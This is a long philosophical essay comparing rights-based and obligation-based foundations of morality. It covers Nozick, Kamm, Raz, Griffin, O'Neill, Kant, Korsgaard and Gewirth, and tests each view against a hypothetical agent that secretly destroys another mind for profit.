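A philosopher can accept either theory without thinking that morality begins with rights. Robert Nozick opens *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by asserting that individuals have rights, and that there are things no one may do to them. He understands rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of protecting rights. He imagines a mob, enraged by a crime, that will kill and burn unless someone punishes an innocent man for it. Punishing him would keep violations of rights to a minimum, but Nozick thinks we must not do it. He would likewise forbid our agent's act even if the agent planned to spend its profit on saving two other minds from the same damage. He leaves open whether averting a catastrophe could justify an exception.

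It can seem irrational to forbid one violation of rights when it would prevent two. Kamm replies in the second volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1996) that the prohibition reflects the status of persons. A person is highly inviolable if others may not harm her even to prevent more harms of the same kind. If it were permissible to damage one person's mind to save two others from the same damage, all three would have a lower status, because it would be permissible to damage any of them for such a purpose. If the agent refrains and someone else damages the two, they suffer a terrible wrong but keep their status, because it depends on what others are permitted to do to them. Shelly Kagan has objected that persons could also have a high status because others must save them even when this greatly harms someone else. Making everyone more inviolable makes everyone less savable, so Kamm has to show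 why inviolability matters more.

J. L. Mackie defends a general version of the view in *Can There Be A Right-Based Moral Theory?* (1978). He takes his question from Ronald Dworkin, who had classified political theories by whether they treat goals, rights or duties as fundamental. Mackie argues that duties are a strange place to begin because they are irksome and we are glad that other people have them mainly for the protection they give us, whereas we may well want to have rights. He rejects a single goal for everyone because people want different lives and keep changing their minds about how to live. He instead makes central the right of persons "progressively to choose how they shall live".

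Mackie's later essay in Frey's collection is more specific. He begins with the idea that everyone should have a fair go, and proposes basic rights to life, health, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, among others. Most can give way when they conflict. Mackie prefers to settle conflicts by ensuring that one person's rights are not infringed more than another's, and he rejects minimising the total infringement. His view is more flexible than Nozick's but also condemns the secret damage, because a victim loses all its future choices, while an agent that refrains loses a profit.

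### What a right explains about the secret damage

Frey's introduction to the collection describes a worry about utilitarianism that draws people to rights. A classical utilitarian, who judges acts solely by how much pleasure and pain they produce, can object to killing because it affects other people badly and reduces the amount of pleasure in the world. Neither objection remains if a killing has no bad effects on others and the killer creates an equally happy person to replace the victim. Our agent could try the same defence, since nobody will ever know about the damage and the agent might build or raise another mind to replace the victim. A rights theorist can answer that creating the new mind may be good but does not compensate the one the agent damaged.

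Rights also explain who has a complaint. In a 1970 essay, Joel Feinberg imagined Nowheresville, where people are kind and do their duties but nobody has rights. Feinberg thought they lack the practice of claiming things as their due, and with it part of their self-respect. In Nowheresville, the secret damage might be wrong only in the way that felling redwoods for fun might be. If the victim has a right, it can object beforehand and demand that the agent stop, and other people can take up its complaint when it no longer can. Adam Smith reached a similar result through the resentment a spectator imagines on the victim's behalf. A rights theorist can add that this resentment would be justified, because the agent took something the victim was entitled to keep.

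### What grounds the right?

Raz doesn't think morality as a whole could start from rights. In his essay for Frey, he says that the owner of a Van Gogh has a duty not to destroy it, though nobody has a right that he preserve it. He also thinks that you ought to let a neighbour who has locked himself out use your phone, but have no duty to do so, and he doubts that a theory consisting of rights and duties can give such reasons their proper importance. One could reply that rights are the foundation only of the part of morality that limits what we may do to others, the part that matters here. Raz answers that we can't identify people's rights while knowing nothing about what makes their lives worthwhile. If he is right, we need to explain why the mind has a right against this damage.

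If we treat the right not to have one's mind destroyed as basic, we can offer only an assertion to an agent that denies it, and we have no way to decide which beings have it. Still, every theory stops explaining somewhere, and this right is not a strange place to stop. Thomas Nagel complained in a 1975 review that Nozick had given his libertarianism no foundations, but Nozick does look for some in the book. He asks which features of persons could explain the moral constraints on how we treat them, and conjectures that the answer involves the capacity to shape one's life by an overall plan, which he connects with having a meaningful life. Mackie denied that there are any objective moral truths, so he held, as Raz puts it, that we should invent a right-based morality. People who want its protections have a reason to adopt it, but an agent certain that it will never need them does not, and is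 in much the same position as Hume's knave.

On Raz's own account, the right protects an interest and is ultimately grounded in the value of the victim's well-being. There can therefore be rights against pain as well as against damage to one's purposes. The right is also a middle step between the interest and the duty. The agent can agree that the victim has an interest in keeping its mind and still ask why that should limit anyone else. Raz assumes that some beings' well-being has ultimate value and does not derive this from anything the agent already accepts.

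James Griffin says in *On Human Rights* (2008) that human rights protect our "normative agency", which he defines as "our capacity to choose and to pursue our conception of a worthwhile life" (quoted in Corradetti, *Master Theory and Practice of Human Rights*, 2015). He bases these rights on the three values of autonomy, liberty and minimum provision (quoted in *Griffin on Human Rights*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Roughly, people need to be able to choose for themselves, to act on their choices without others blocking them, and to have enough education and resources for the choices to be real. On this view, the secret damage is an unusually clear violation because it directly attacks the capacity to choose.

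Griffin's critics think agency is too narrow a foundation for human rights. *Agency and Human Rights* (2009) asks whether agency alone can explain the right against torture, and why freedom from great pain should not also ground rights. A torturer who leaves his victim's powers of choice intact still seems to violate her rights, in large part because of the pain. *The Languages of Rights and of Human Rights* (2010) objects that Griffin gives human rights only to functioning agents, and considers human beings trapped in bodies that do not function. This objection is especially troubling in cases of torture, because a victim who has lost the capacity for agency might have no human right against further mistreatment.

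If Griffin is right, the agent must not do the damage because the other mind has a right, and the mind has that right because it is an agent. The obligation is therefore based on agency, and the right is one result. Gewirth also arrives at rights, starting from what an agent must claim for itself. An opponent of the agency account must therefore take the right as a starting point or derive it from something else, such as well-being. Tasioulas's *On the Foundations of Human Rights*, for instance, distinguishes accounts based on agency from those based on needs. Griffin and Gewirth differ in what they have to prove. An agent that cares only about its own capacity to choose can reject Griffin's claim that the same capacity is valuable in others, while Gewirth tries to show that the agent cannot consistently do so.

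### O'Neill on whose obligation it is

O'Neill believes that theories which begin with rights start in the wrong place. She argues in *Bounds of Justice* that ethics should address agents who are working out what to do, and that principles of obligation are more basic than rights. Her best-known argument compares a right not to be injured with a right to food. If everyone has a right not to be injured, everyone has a duty not to injure, and when a child is injured we can ask who did it. But even if every child has a right to food, no single adult has a duty to feed every hungry child, and none could. Until people or institutions have divided up the work, nobody can say which adults have wronged a particular child who goes hungry. O'Neill concludes that the child's claim is indeterminate until someone has the duty to meet it. In *Justice Across Boundaries*, she makes the related complaint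 that theorists who concentrate on rights ignore the obligations needed to realise them and the capacities of those who must carry out these obligations.

Starting with rights can also make us overlook some duties entirely. If I ought to help some people in need but may choose whom, none of them has a right to my help. *Rights Thinking* similarly argues that people who think purely in terms of rights recognise no general obligation of benevolence, because nobody in particular has a right to another person's benevolence. Someone who starts with obligations can recognise both the duty to help and the duty not to injure.

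Rights theorists can reply that a right may exist before anyone has settled who must do what. Raz says that no closed list of duties corresponds to a right, because new circumstances can create new duties from an old right. His example is the right to political participation. He thinks this old right gives governments a duty to publish their plans before deciding on them, but only in modern states, with their huge bureaucracies. In the same way, the child's right to food could be the reason why a society must give someone the job of feeding her. This reply is good because it explains what is wrong with a society that never gives anyone the job. But while nobody in particular has the duty to feed her, she can't say who has wronged her, and rights were supposed to make that clear. A rights theorist could say that everyone who can help must at least help to set up a fair arrangement. The child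 would then have a complaint against those who refuse, although working out how much each of them owes requires the attention to obligations that O'Neill recommends.

The secret damage involves no such indeterminacy, because everyone has the duty to leave the other mind alone and it is clear who has broken it. O'Neill's argument about help therefore gives us no reason to put the obligation before the right here. Her point about addressing agents is harder to set aside, because an agent that hears about the victim's right can still ask why that right should affect its decision. O'Neill wants an answer the agent could reach by its own reasoning, and she looks for it in Kant's idea that some principles could not be principles for everyone.

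## Kant and O'Neill: principles that not all agents could adopt

Kant uses the word "maxim" for the principle on which someone acts. A full maxim includes the act, the circumstances and the purpose, as in "when I have a free morning I will go running, to stay healthy". In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that we may act only on maxims that we could at the same time will as universal laws. This is the best-known version of the categorical imperative, his name for the basic principle of morality. An agent can apply it without consulting anyone's feelings or first deciding who has which rights.

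### The false promise

In Kant's example, a man needs money and can borrow it only by promising to repay it, which he knows he can't do. His maxim is to make such a promise whenever he is short of money. To test it, he imagines it as a law of nature, so that everyone who is short of money makes false promises, and asks whether his plan could still work. Kant says that it could not, because the plan depends on most people not making false promises, and under this law lenders would laugh at his promise. The man would have to want lenders to believe him while willing a law under which they never would.

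The borrower wants a loan, and this purpose conflicts with the law, which would produce a world without promises. Hegel objected that such a world contains no contradiction, but Kant's argument doesn't need it to. Nor is Kant predicting that one lie will ruin the credit system.

Kant thinks that other maxims could be universal laws, although no rational agent could will them to be. His example is a prosperous man who decides never to help people in trouble. We can conceive of a world where everyone lives like this, and Kant says the human race could survive in it. But the man will sometimes need help himself, and by willing the law he would deprive himself of it. Kant holds that we violate a strict duty when we act on a maxim we can't conceive as a law. When we act on a maxim that we can conceive as a law but can't will as one, we violate a wider duty, such as the duty to help, which leaves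 us some choice about how to fulfil it.

The secret damage presumably violates a strict duty, but it is not much like the false promise. A promise depends on a convention that universal cheating would destroy. Destroying a mind's ability to form purposes depends on no convention and would work just as well if everyone did it. Korsgaard suggested a way around this difficulty in a 1985 essay. She argued that people who use violence for gain want to keep what they gain, but nobody could be sure of keeping anything if everyone did the same. Likewise, our agent wants to enjoy its profit, but it would have to will a law that allows others to destroy its ability to enjoy anything.

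This works well for an agent that others can easily reach, but an agent they can rarely reach might accept the risk. A Kantian can add that any agent with purposes must will to keep the ability to pursue them, and so cannot will a law that lets others take it away. But then the secret damage fails in the same way as the refusal to help, and the duty not to destroy someone's mind becomes one of the duties that leave us some choice, which can't be right.

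### Humanity as an end

Kant's formula of humanity fits the case better. It requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. Reath, in *Contemporary Kantian Ethics*, explains "humanity" as the capacity for autonomous rational choice, which includes setting ends for oneself, judging what one has reason to do and acting on values one finds reasonable. Kant also calls it rational nature. He argues that every rational being necessarily regards its own existence as an end, on grounds that hold equally for every other rational being.

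Kant allows us to use people as means, which we do all the time. *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief* (O'Neill, 2004) gives the example of cashing a cheque. You use the bank teller to get your money, the teller uses you to earn a living, and you both agree to your parts. On O'Neill's reading, we treat someone as a mere means when we involve them in a scheme to which they could not in principle consent. The false promise is such a scheme, because the lender can't agree to the borrower's real maxim without knowing it, and if she did know it, there would be no scheme.

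Like the lender, the victim of the secret damage doesn't know about the plan and so can't refuse it. An agent that announced its plan and then used force would also wrong the victim, because the victim would have just as little chance to refuse. Even real consent would not settle the matter for Kant. His formula covers humanity in one's own person, so he would deny that a mind may sell its own capacity for choice.

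The formula also requires us to treat others as ends, so it applies even when an agent is only removing the other mind as an obstacle and not using it. O'Neill takes treating others as ends to mean at least respecting each of them as a rational person with maxims of their own. Reath describes the general idea as acting on principles that others could freely endorse, which gives everyone a hypothetical veto over how others treat them. He adds that when an act violates someone's autonomy, the good it would do no longer counts in its favour. On this view, we don't weigh the agent's profit against the victim's loss, however large the profit.

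The formula of humanity condemns the act for the right reason, which is that it destroys rational nature in others. But an agent that doesn't care about this will want to know why it must respect rational nature in others at all.

### Why Kant thinks the law binds every free agent

Kant separates what the moral law requires from why it binds us. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, reconstructs how he works out what it requires. Suppose you have a duty to make only promises you intend to keep, but only because God commands it. This duty would bind only those who must obey God. A categorical imperative has to bind every rational being, so it can't depend on a further law in this way. Once we remove every such condition, the only remaining requirement is that our principles have the form of a law, which means that they could hold for everyone.

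In the third section of the *Groundwork*, Kant tries to show that this law binds us. A rational agent must regard itself as free when it acts, because it cannot think of its decisions as the work of an outside cause. But a will is a kind of cause, and Kant holds that every cause operates according to a law. A free will's law can't come from outside, so the will must give the law to itself. The only law it can give itself is to act on principles with universal form, and this is the moral law.

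Kant then suspects that he has argued in a circle. H. J. Paton pointed out that this is odd, because morality does not appear in any of the premises. Korsgaard thinks Kant is really worried about motivation. He has shown what a free and rational will would do, but not that we can care about doing it, and he assumes that a law can command us only if it can motivate us. He therefore looks for independent evidence that we are free, and finds it in our ability to form ideas that go beyond anything the senses provide, such as the idea of a first cause. He says this pure activity of reason entitles us to think of ourselves as members of an intelligible world beyond the world of the senses, and so as free and subject to the moral law.

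Korsgaard objects that thinking about a first cause is theoretical work, which a being could perhaps do without having a free will. The argument also doesn't explain why we care about morality, and Kant admits at the end of the book that he can't explain how pure reason moves anyone to act.

Three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant reversed the order, arguing that nobody can prove the moral law from something more basic and that it needs no such proof. We are aware of its authority as a "fact of reason", and we learn from it that we are free. Kant imagines a man whose ruler orders him, on pain of immediate execution, to give false evidence against an honest person. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he must admit that he could, and he knows this only because he knows that he ought to.

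Many readers have seen this as a retreat into dogmatism. Korsgaard replies that Kant still argues for the content of the law and treats only its authority over us as a fact of reason. This reply only partly helps, because the unfeeling agent is questioning the law's authority. If the agent says it finds no such fact in its own reason, Kant's 1788 account offers no further argument.

Korsgaard thinks Kant got into this difficulty by misunderstanding ordinary practical reasoning. He thought it easy to explain why someone who wants to be healthy should exercise, because the desire for health supplies the motive. She answers that wanting an end gives nobody a reason to take the means to it, since we want many things we have decided not to pursue. The reason comes from willing the end, and the principle that we must take the means to the ends we will binds every rational being, whatever it wants.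 This principle needs an explanation as much as the moral law does, and she thinks both have the same one. To act is to be the cause of something. My action has to be effective, or I cause nothing, and it has to follow a principle of my own, or I am not the one causing it.

This matters for our agent, which must do tiresome things to earn its profit and does them because its plan requires them. If it accepts reason's authority in carrying out the plan, it can't find that authority uniquely mysterious in morality. It also can't excuse itself by doubting that it is free. Korsgaard imagines that a device in your brain determines everything you think today. You decide to work, realise that the device must have made you decide this, and rebel by going shopping. Then you realise that the device must have caused that too. Trying to outguess the device will never help you decide, so you have to make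 up your mind as if you were free.

However, Korsgaard says Kant still had to prove that the principles we should take as our own laws are those we would accept as laws for anyone in our circumstances. Otherwise, an agent could give itself the law of pursuing its own profit. Kant saw no contradiction in such an agent. In a footnote in his late book on religion, he says that a supremely rational being might calculate how to satisfy its desires without even suspecting that there is a moral law. Korsgaard quotes the footnote to show how far Kant remained from her view that both principles belong to the nature of action. If Kant was right, our agent might be such a being.

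### O'Neill's plurality of vulnerable agents

O'Neill keeps Kant's question about universal principles but doesn't begin with freedom or an intelligible world. In *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries*, O'Neill (1989) asks what principles could hold for many different agents who can affect one another and are neither perfectly rational nor independent of each other. She abstracts from the differences between these agents but refuses to idealise them. A theory abstracts when it leaves out whether people are rich or poor, and idealises when it assumes that they have perfect information. *Em direção à justiça e à virtude* (2006), a review of her book *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996), lists three assumptions: there are other agents, they are connected to us, and their powers are limited.

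These assumptions exclude situations where questions of justice wouldn't arise. If instinct or some pre-established harmony coordinated everyone's actions, there would be no conflict to settle. O'Neill also refuses to rely on shared traditions, because they have often left out women and foreigners. She argues that people who exclude others in this way are usually acting in bad faith. They expect foreigners to trade and negotiate, and women to follow complicated social rules, but deny that these are agents to whom they owe justice. Avoiding bad faith requires including everyone with whom we interact or think we could. The ancient inhabitants of the Andes could ignore the Anglo-Saxons without injustice because neither group could reach the other.

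O'Neill then considers which principles such agents could not all adopt. If everyone adopted a principle of deception, there would be no trust left to exploit. People cannot act on a principle of coercion while others are coercing them, or on a principle of violence when violence has damaged their agency. In general, she says, you cannot be committed to everyone's having your principles if those principles depend on "destroying, paralysing or undercutting" other people's capacities for action.

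The secret damage is an extreme instance of what O'Neill describes. The agent cannot claim to have no dealings with the other mind, because it can reach that mind and is planning around the purposes it means to destroy. O'Neill also suggests a practical test of whether an arrangement is just: whether the people it affects could refuse or renegotiate it. The agent's plan prevents the victim from refusing beforehand and leaves nobody to renegotiate afterwards.

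O'Neill says that we must reject injury as a basic principle. This rules out injuring people systematically or for no good reason, but not all injury, since we may still use force to defend the innocent. In a footnote she says that coercion which enforces the law may similarly express a commitment against coercion, if people can be safe from coercion only in this way.

### Baxter's objection

In *Environmental Values, Anthropocentrism and Speciesism* (1997), O'Neill proposed basing environmental ethics on the obligations of agents. She argued that a basic obligation must be a principle that everyone could adopt, though "not necessarily" one that everyone could carry out. She rejected "injure others" because its victims might be unable to injure anyone in turn. Baxter (1999), in *Environmental Ethics*, objected that everyone could still adopt this principle, even if not everyone could carry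 it out.

The obvious reply is that the victims can't carry out the principle precisely because everyone has adopted it. Baxter answers that whether people who try to injure one another succeed is contingent. If some agents could not carry out a principle because illness had paralysed them, we would not say that the principle fails the test, and he sees no good reason to treat victims of injury differently. O'Neill needs a principle that is logically self-defeating. Baxter's example is the etiquette rule that when two people reach a narrow doorway, each should always go through after the other. If everyone follows this rule, nobody goes first, so nobody can go second.

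There is good reason to treat injury differently from paralysis through illness, because everyone who adopts a principle of injuring others aims at the first and not the second. If I will that everyone have this aim, I will that they try to do something that would stop some of them from acting on it. O'Neill assumes from the start that agents are vulnerable, so some of these attempts will succeed, and she does not need the principle to fail in every logically possible world.

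This reply is not enough by itself, because everyone who enters a chess tournament can permissibly aim to win it, even though each player's success would frustrate the others. O'Neill has to say that injury is different because it damages people's ability to act. A beaten chess player can enter the next tournament, but a mind that has permanently lost the ability to form purposes can't adopt any principle. Baxter's distinction between adopting a principle and carrying it out therefore helps our agent much less than it helps someone who breaks another person's arm, since the victim can still hold the principle of injuring others.

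Baxter could still say that everyone might adopt the principle at the start, each hoping to strike first, and that they might even guard themselves so well that nobody ever got hurt. To exclude this, O'Neill needs a stronger condition, that everyone could keep holding a principle while others act on it. This is reasonable for agents who share a world, and she does say that a principle everyone adopts becomes part of the background to everything they do. But it means that we reject the damage because its victim can no longer hold principles, and an agent may ask why that should matter to it. Baxter makes a similar point when he doubts that anyone can explain what is wrong with self-contradiction without appealing to some value.

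The argument does establish that the agent's plan relies on others not living as it does. The plan needs a victim that is off its guard, and victims are off their guard only where most people leave each other's minds alone. In *Of love, torture, sympathy and very* (Times Higher Education, 1997), the reviewer Shabbir Akhtar complained that O'Neill's rules are too meagre to support an ethics. They have enough content to cover the secret damage, but an agent may not mind being an exception.

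### Maxims made to measure

An agent might also try to pass the test by describing its maxim very narrowly. Suppose the borrower's maxim is to make a false promise to a red-haired lender named Albert on the last Tuesday in May. Even if everyone adopted that maxim, few people would ever have occasion to act on it, and promises would be as credible as before. Elizabeth Anscombe complained in 1958 that Kant's test is useless unless we know which descriptions of an act are relevant.

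Kantians answer that a maxim is the principle someone really acts on. O'Neill says the test applies to the agent's actual intention, not to a "prettified version". We can often tell which details belong to the intention by imagining them changed. If the borrower would have lied just as readily to a dark-haired lender named Bruno, then Albert's name and hair weren't part of his maxim. Similarly, our agent can't make its plan pass the test by mentioning the victim's location if it would have damaged any other mind for the same profit.

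The same answer helps with harmless maxims that seem to fail O'Neill's test. A woman shops late at night because the shop is empty then. If everyone did this, the shop would be full. But her underlying principle is to shop when it is convenient, and if the crowds came at night she would go in the morning. O'Neill tests people's most basic principles, and this woman's principle does not depend on others behaving differently from her.

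Some narrow maxims, however, are sincere. An agent that nobody can harm might hold the principle that those who are beyond harm may damage the minds of others for profit. It might care about this condition and be willing to give up the practice if it became vulnerable. It could will its principle as a law without risk to its own purposes, so Korsgaard's way of finding a contradiction doesn't work here. O'Neill's stronger condition still rules the principle out, because the victims could not go on holding it. So does the formula of humanity, because the victims have no chance to refuse. But both objections depend on what happens to the victims, and nothing so far shows why this agent should reason from their position as well as its own.

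## Gewirth: from an agent's own needs to the rights of all agents

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth begins with something the agent wants for itself, rather than with anyone else's position. He argues that an agent who wants anything at all must claim certain rights, and cannot then consistently refuse them to others. If he is right, the agent that plans to destroy another mind's purposes for profit has already accepted a premise that leads to rejecting the plan, namely that the profit is worth having.

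### The argument in six steps

The steps are in the first person because each one states what an agent must accept from its own point of view.

1. "I am acting for a purpose that I count as good." Gewirth thinks this is part of what acting means, since to act is to choose freely to do something for the sake of a result. "Good" means only "worth achieving", by whatever standard the agent uses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a burglar, who counts his burglary as good in this sense, and a man who eats and drinks as much as he can while knowing that it is bad for him. Someone who denied this step would be saying that he was freely going to some trouble for a result he saw no point in achieving.

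2. "My freedom and well-being are necessary to my acting successfully." A mountaineer and a tomato grower need different skills, but both need to be alive, reasonably healthy and in control of what they do. Freedom is control of one's behaviour through one's own informed and unforced choice, and well-being covers the other abilities and resources that every kind of purpose requires. An agent that values its purposes must value what they all depend on. It can stop needing a rope by giving up mountaineering, but it cannot give up every purpose and still act.

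3. "I must have freedom and well-being." This "must" expresses a commitment and not a prediction. Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, bases it on the principle that anyone who wants an end ought to take the necessary means or give up the end. An agent that rejected this principle would not understand what acting is for. Beyleveld adds that an agent may knowingly let its ability to act suffer, or even end it, so the full claim is "I must have these things unless I am willing to lose them". This allows a mind to consent to damage that Kant would forbid.

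4. "Other people ought not to take them from me." Other people can destroy my freedom and well-being. If I said that they may, I would be accepting the loss of something I have just said I must have, and Gewirth considers this a contradiction. By the same reasoning, others ought to help me keep these goods when I can't do so by myself.

5. "I have a right to freedom and well-being." Gewirth thinks this restates the previous step, since to have a claim in Hohfeld's sense is for others to have a duty to you. He calls the right prudential, because so far its only justification is that the agent needs these goods for its own purposes.

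6. "All agents have rights to freedom and well-being." Suppose I say that I have the right because I am unusually clever. I then imply that I would lose it if I were duller. But if I were duller I would still be an agent, and by the first five steps I would still have to claim the right. I must therefore say that I have it simply because I am an agent, and grant it to every other agent, though many critics reply that I need only admit that the others will claim it too. Gewirth includes anyone we can expect to act in the future, such as a person who is asleep.

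Gewirth derives the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC) from this conclusion. The PGC requires every agent to respect its own generic rights and those of the people its actions affect. These are the rights to freedom and well-being, which he calls generic because every kind of action requires these goods.

### What an agent must accept

Gewirth calls his method "dialectically necessary". It is dialectical because each step reports what someone accepts, and necessary because he thinks no agent can avoid accepting it. Each of the six steps could begin with the words "every agent must accept that". Without those words, the argument would go from the fact that agents need freedom and well-being to the conclusion that they have a right to them, which is the kind of step Hume criticized.

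With this prefix, the argument starts from a judgement of value. If Maria judges that a drink is worth the walk to the well, we can work out what else she has to accept to be consistent. Nothing about what is good follows from the mere fact that she is thirsty. Gewirth thinks he doesn't have to derive the first value from a fact, because agents supply it themselves whenever they act.

However, the conclusion is still about what agents must hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that, strictly speaking, Gewirth has proved that every rational agent must hold that all agents have rights, not that all agents have them. Gewirth thinks this makes no practical difference, because a rational agent ought to do whatever it must logically accept that it ought to do. This is not obvious, because an agent may be unable to avoid a false belief. In Korsgaard's example, a device determines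 all your thoughts, but you still have to deliberate as if you were free. Beyleveld, in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, says the argument succeeds only if, in addition, a principle binds agents when they have to accept it.

Even without this condition, the argument would imply that our agent could not coherently believe it was free to do the damage, though the agent could say that the damage might not really be wrong.

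Beyleveld also corrects a common description of the argument, which he had sometimes used himself. An agent that rejects the PGC mistakenly accepts something incompatible with understanding itself as an agent. This is not quite the same kind of contradiction as calling a shape both round and square.

### Levels of well-being and conflicts of rights

Gewirth divides well-being into three levels. Basic well-being includes life, health, mental equilibrium and the food and shelter that maintain them. Nonsubtractive well-being is what agents need to keep their abilities undiminished, and theft, broken promises and slander damage it. Additive well-being is what they need to increase their abilities, such as education, income, self-esteem and courage. A starving carpenter lacks basic well-being. If someone steals her tools, she loses nonsubtractive well-being, and if nobody will teach her a new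 technique, she misses out on additive well-being.

When rights conflict, Gewirth usually gives priority to the good that is more necessary for action. This makes the secret damage an easy case, because the victim would permanently lose its freedom and mental equilibrium, while the agent would gain wealth, which belongs to additive well-being. It doesn't matter that the agent feels nothing or that nobody will find out, because neither fact changes what the victim needs. The agent would be denying another agent rights that it must claim for itself, and Gewirth thinks others may use as much force as necessary to prevent this.

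Agents also have a duty to help people who can't secure their own freedom and well-being, provided that they can do so without giving up anything comparable. A person must save a drowning child even if it ruins their clothes. Similarly, a bystander who could protect the victim in our case by sending a warning must send it, because refusing would deny in practice that the victim's rights are equal to his own. But even if our agent needed the profit to stay alive, it couldn't demand the victim's mind as a form of help, since nobody has to give up a basic good to secure someone else's.

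O'Neill complained that a right to food leaves open who must feed a hungry child. Gewirth partly answers this in *The Community of Rights* (1996), where he gives the task to the state, which acts for all its members and can tax those able to pay. This answer is less helpful where there is no working state, which is often where hungry children live.

Conflicts are harder when someone can protect many people only by wronging one. In Gewirth's example, terrorists threaten to use nuclear weapons against a city unless Abrams publicly tortures his mother to death. Gewirth says that Abrams must refuse and that his mother's right not to suffer this is absolute, even though thousands of lives would seem to outweigh one if we compared only how necessary the goods are. He appeals to the "principle of the intervening action," which holds that I am not morally responsible for a harm if my act or omission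 leads to it only because someone else then chooses to bring it about. So the terrorists would be responsible for the deaths, not Abrams.

By the same reasoning, our agent couldn't excuse destroying one mind by saying that somebody had threatened to destroy two others if it refused. Nozick and Kamm would agree, but they base this verdict on constraints that protect the victim, whereas Gewirth bases it on the limits of the agent's responsibility. His principle seems too lenient as it stands, because it would excuse a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a customer after hearing whom the customer plans to stab. Gewirth could reply that the shopkeeper had an easy way to protect the victim, while Abrams could protect the city only by torturing someone. That difference is relevant, but it concerns what each of them would have to do to prevent the harm, so the intervening action no longer explains the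 verdict.

### Does needing something give me a right to it?

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre accepts that agents need freedom and well-being and must want them, but he denies that agents must therefore claim a right to them. If I have a right to something, others ought not to stop me from having it, but this doesn't follow if I only need it or would benefit from it. If I claim a right because I have some feature, I must also grant that right to everyone else who has the feature, but saying that I need something doesn't commit me to this. If MacIntyre is correct, Gewirth reaches a universal conclusion only by introducing the idea of a right without justifying it.

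MacIntyre also argues that claims to rights make sense only in societies with rules that establish them. He compares claiming a right anywhere else to trying to pay by cheque in a society without money. Since some societies have had no such rules, he concludes that claiming rights can't be essential to being a rational agent.

Gewirth answered MacIntyre in *Rights and Virtues* (1984) and, after MacIntyre replied, in *A Brief Rejoinder* (1985). In the rejoinder he says that all agents characteristically want to achieve their purposes, not just people in modern individualistic societies. He says that agents base their claims on the needs of action, and that the "must" in these claims is the familiar one people use to advocate what should be done. This is a good answer to the comparison with cheques. A peasant who had never heard of rights could still protest when a soldier took her grain, and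 mean that he ought not to take it. But his answer doesn't show that every agent has to make a protest with that meaning.

Gewirth argues that if I don't think others ought to leave my life alone, I must find it acceptable to lose it. An old puzzle about two shipwrecked sailors suggests otherwise. The sailors have a plank that can keep only one of them afloat. Each needs it to live and will fight to keep it, yet each can admit that the other has no reason to let go and is doing nothing he ought not to do. Each sailor finds it entirely unacceptable to drown, but he makes no claim about what the other ought to do.

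Kramer (1999), in *Reason Without Reasons*, raises a related objection. He says that someone has a reason to do something if it would further their interests or if a valid moral precept requires it. At this point Gewirth has not established any moral precepts, so he can appeal only to people's interests, and respecting my need for freedom may not further anyone else's interests. Kramer adds that Gewirth can't assume that agents care about each other as two people in love do, because that would presuppose the mutual support he has to establish.

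Beyleveld thinks critics wrongly accuse Gewirth of confusing what I must have with what others ought to do. On his account, I do not merely report a need, because I must oppose interference with my freedom and well-being. He traces much of the misunderstanding to two meanings of "prudential". A claim can be prudential because the agent's own needs justify it, or because nobody has yet shown that the agent must treat other agents' claims as if they were its own. So I may address an "ought" to you based on my needs before anyone has shown that either of us must take the other's needs into account. This makes the argument harder to dismiss as a mistake about words. But when the sailor tells his rival to let go, while admitting that this gives the rival no reason to, it is unclear what his demand adds to his determination to keep the plank.

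Beyleveld has a newer argument that he believes refutes all scepticism about this step. Suppose an agent, Agnes, decides to be impartial and treat Brian's need for freedom and well-being exactly as she has to treat her own. Beyleveld says she would then have to grant Brian a right to them. Impartiality only requires her to take the same attitude towards his need as towards her own, so her attitude towards her own need must already amount to claiming a right.

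This does not follow. Agnes starts by accepting that she ought to protect her own freedom and well-being. When she becomes impartial, she accepts that she ought to protect Brian's too. This looks like a right of Brian's because it requires something of Agnes for his sake, but her original commitment bound only herself. Similarly, if I resolve to water your plants as carefully as I water mine, you may now have a claim on me, but I was never claiming that you ought to water mine.

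### A computer-checked proof

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, translated the argument into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a computer program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the steps before it. They combined a logic of obligation with David Kaplan's logic for words such as "I". In Kaplan's logic, a sentence such as "I am here now" is valid because it is true whenever anyone utters it, even though it isn't true in every possible situation. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used this kind of validity to represent what every agent must accept from its own point of view.

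The program confirmed that the conclusion follows from the premises. Gewirth had already supplied several of these: agents count their purposes as good, they also count as good whatever they need for those purposes, and they need freedom and well-being for every purpose. To make the proof work, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used premises that Gewirth had left implicit or had not stated in this form:

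- Anyone who is an agent is one from every agent's point of view.
- If something is possible and is necessarily good for an agent, it ought to be the case.
- Every agent could have freedom and well-being, and could also lack them.
- If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible.
- Someone is interfering with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is not an open possibility.

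The premise that what is necessarily good for an agent ought to be the case assumes much of what MacIntyre denies. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say it was the weakest implicit premise they could find, and it covers only things that an agent counts as good almost by definition. But the "ought" in their logic is not relative to any particular agent. One of our sailors could agree that he cannot do without his life and will fight for it, yet deny that his survival ought to happen. The premise about interference also has the strange implication that whenever a disease makes someone's well-being impossible, somebody must be interfering with it.

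By Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's definition, I have a right to something if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with my having it. This makes the secret damage a violation, but the translation loses the idea that the agent owes it to the victim not to cause the damage.

They also checked that the premises are consistent, since anything follows from contradictory premises. A second program found a model in which all the premises are true. The model has two possible worlds but only one individual, so it doesn't show that the premises can all be true when there are several agents with needs of their own.

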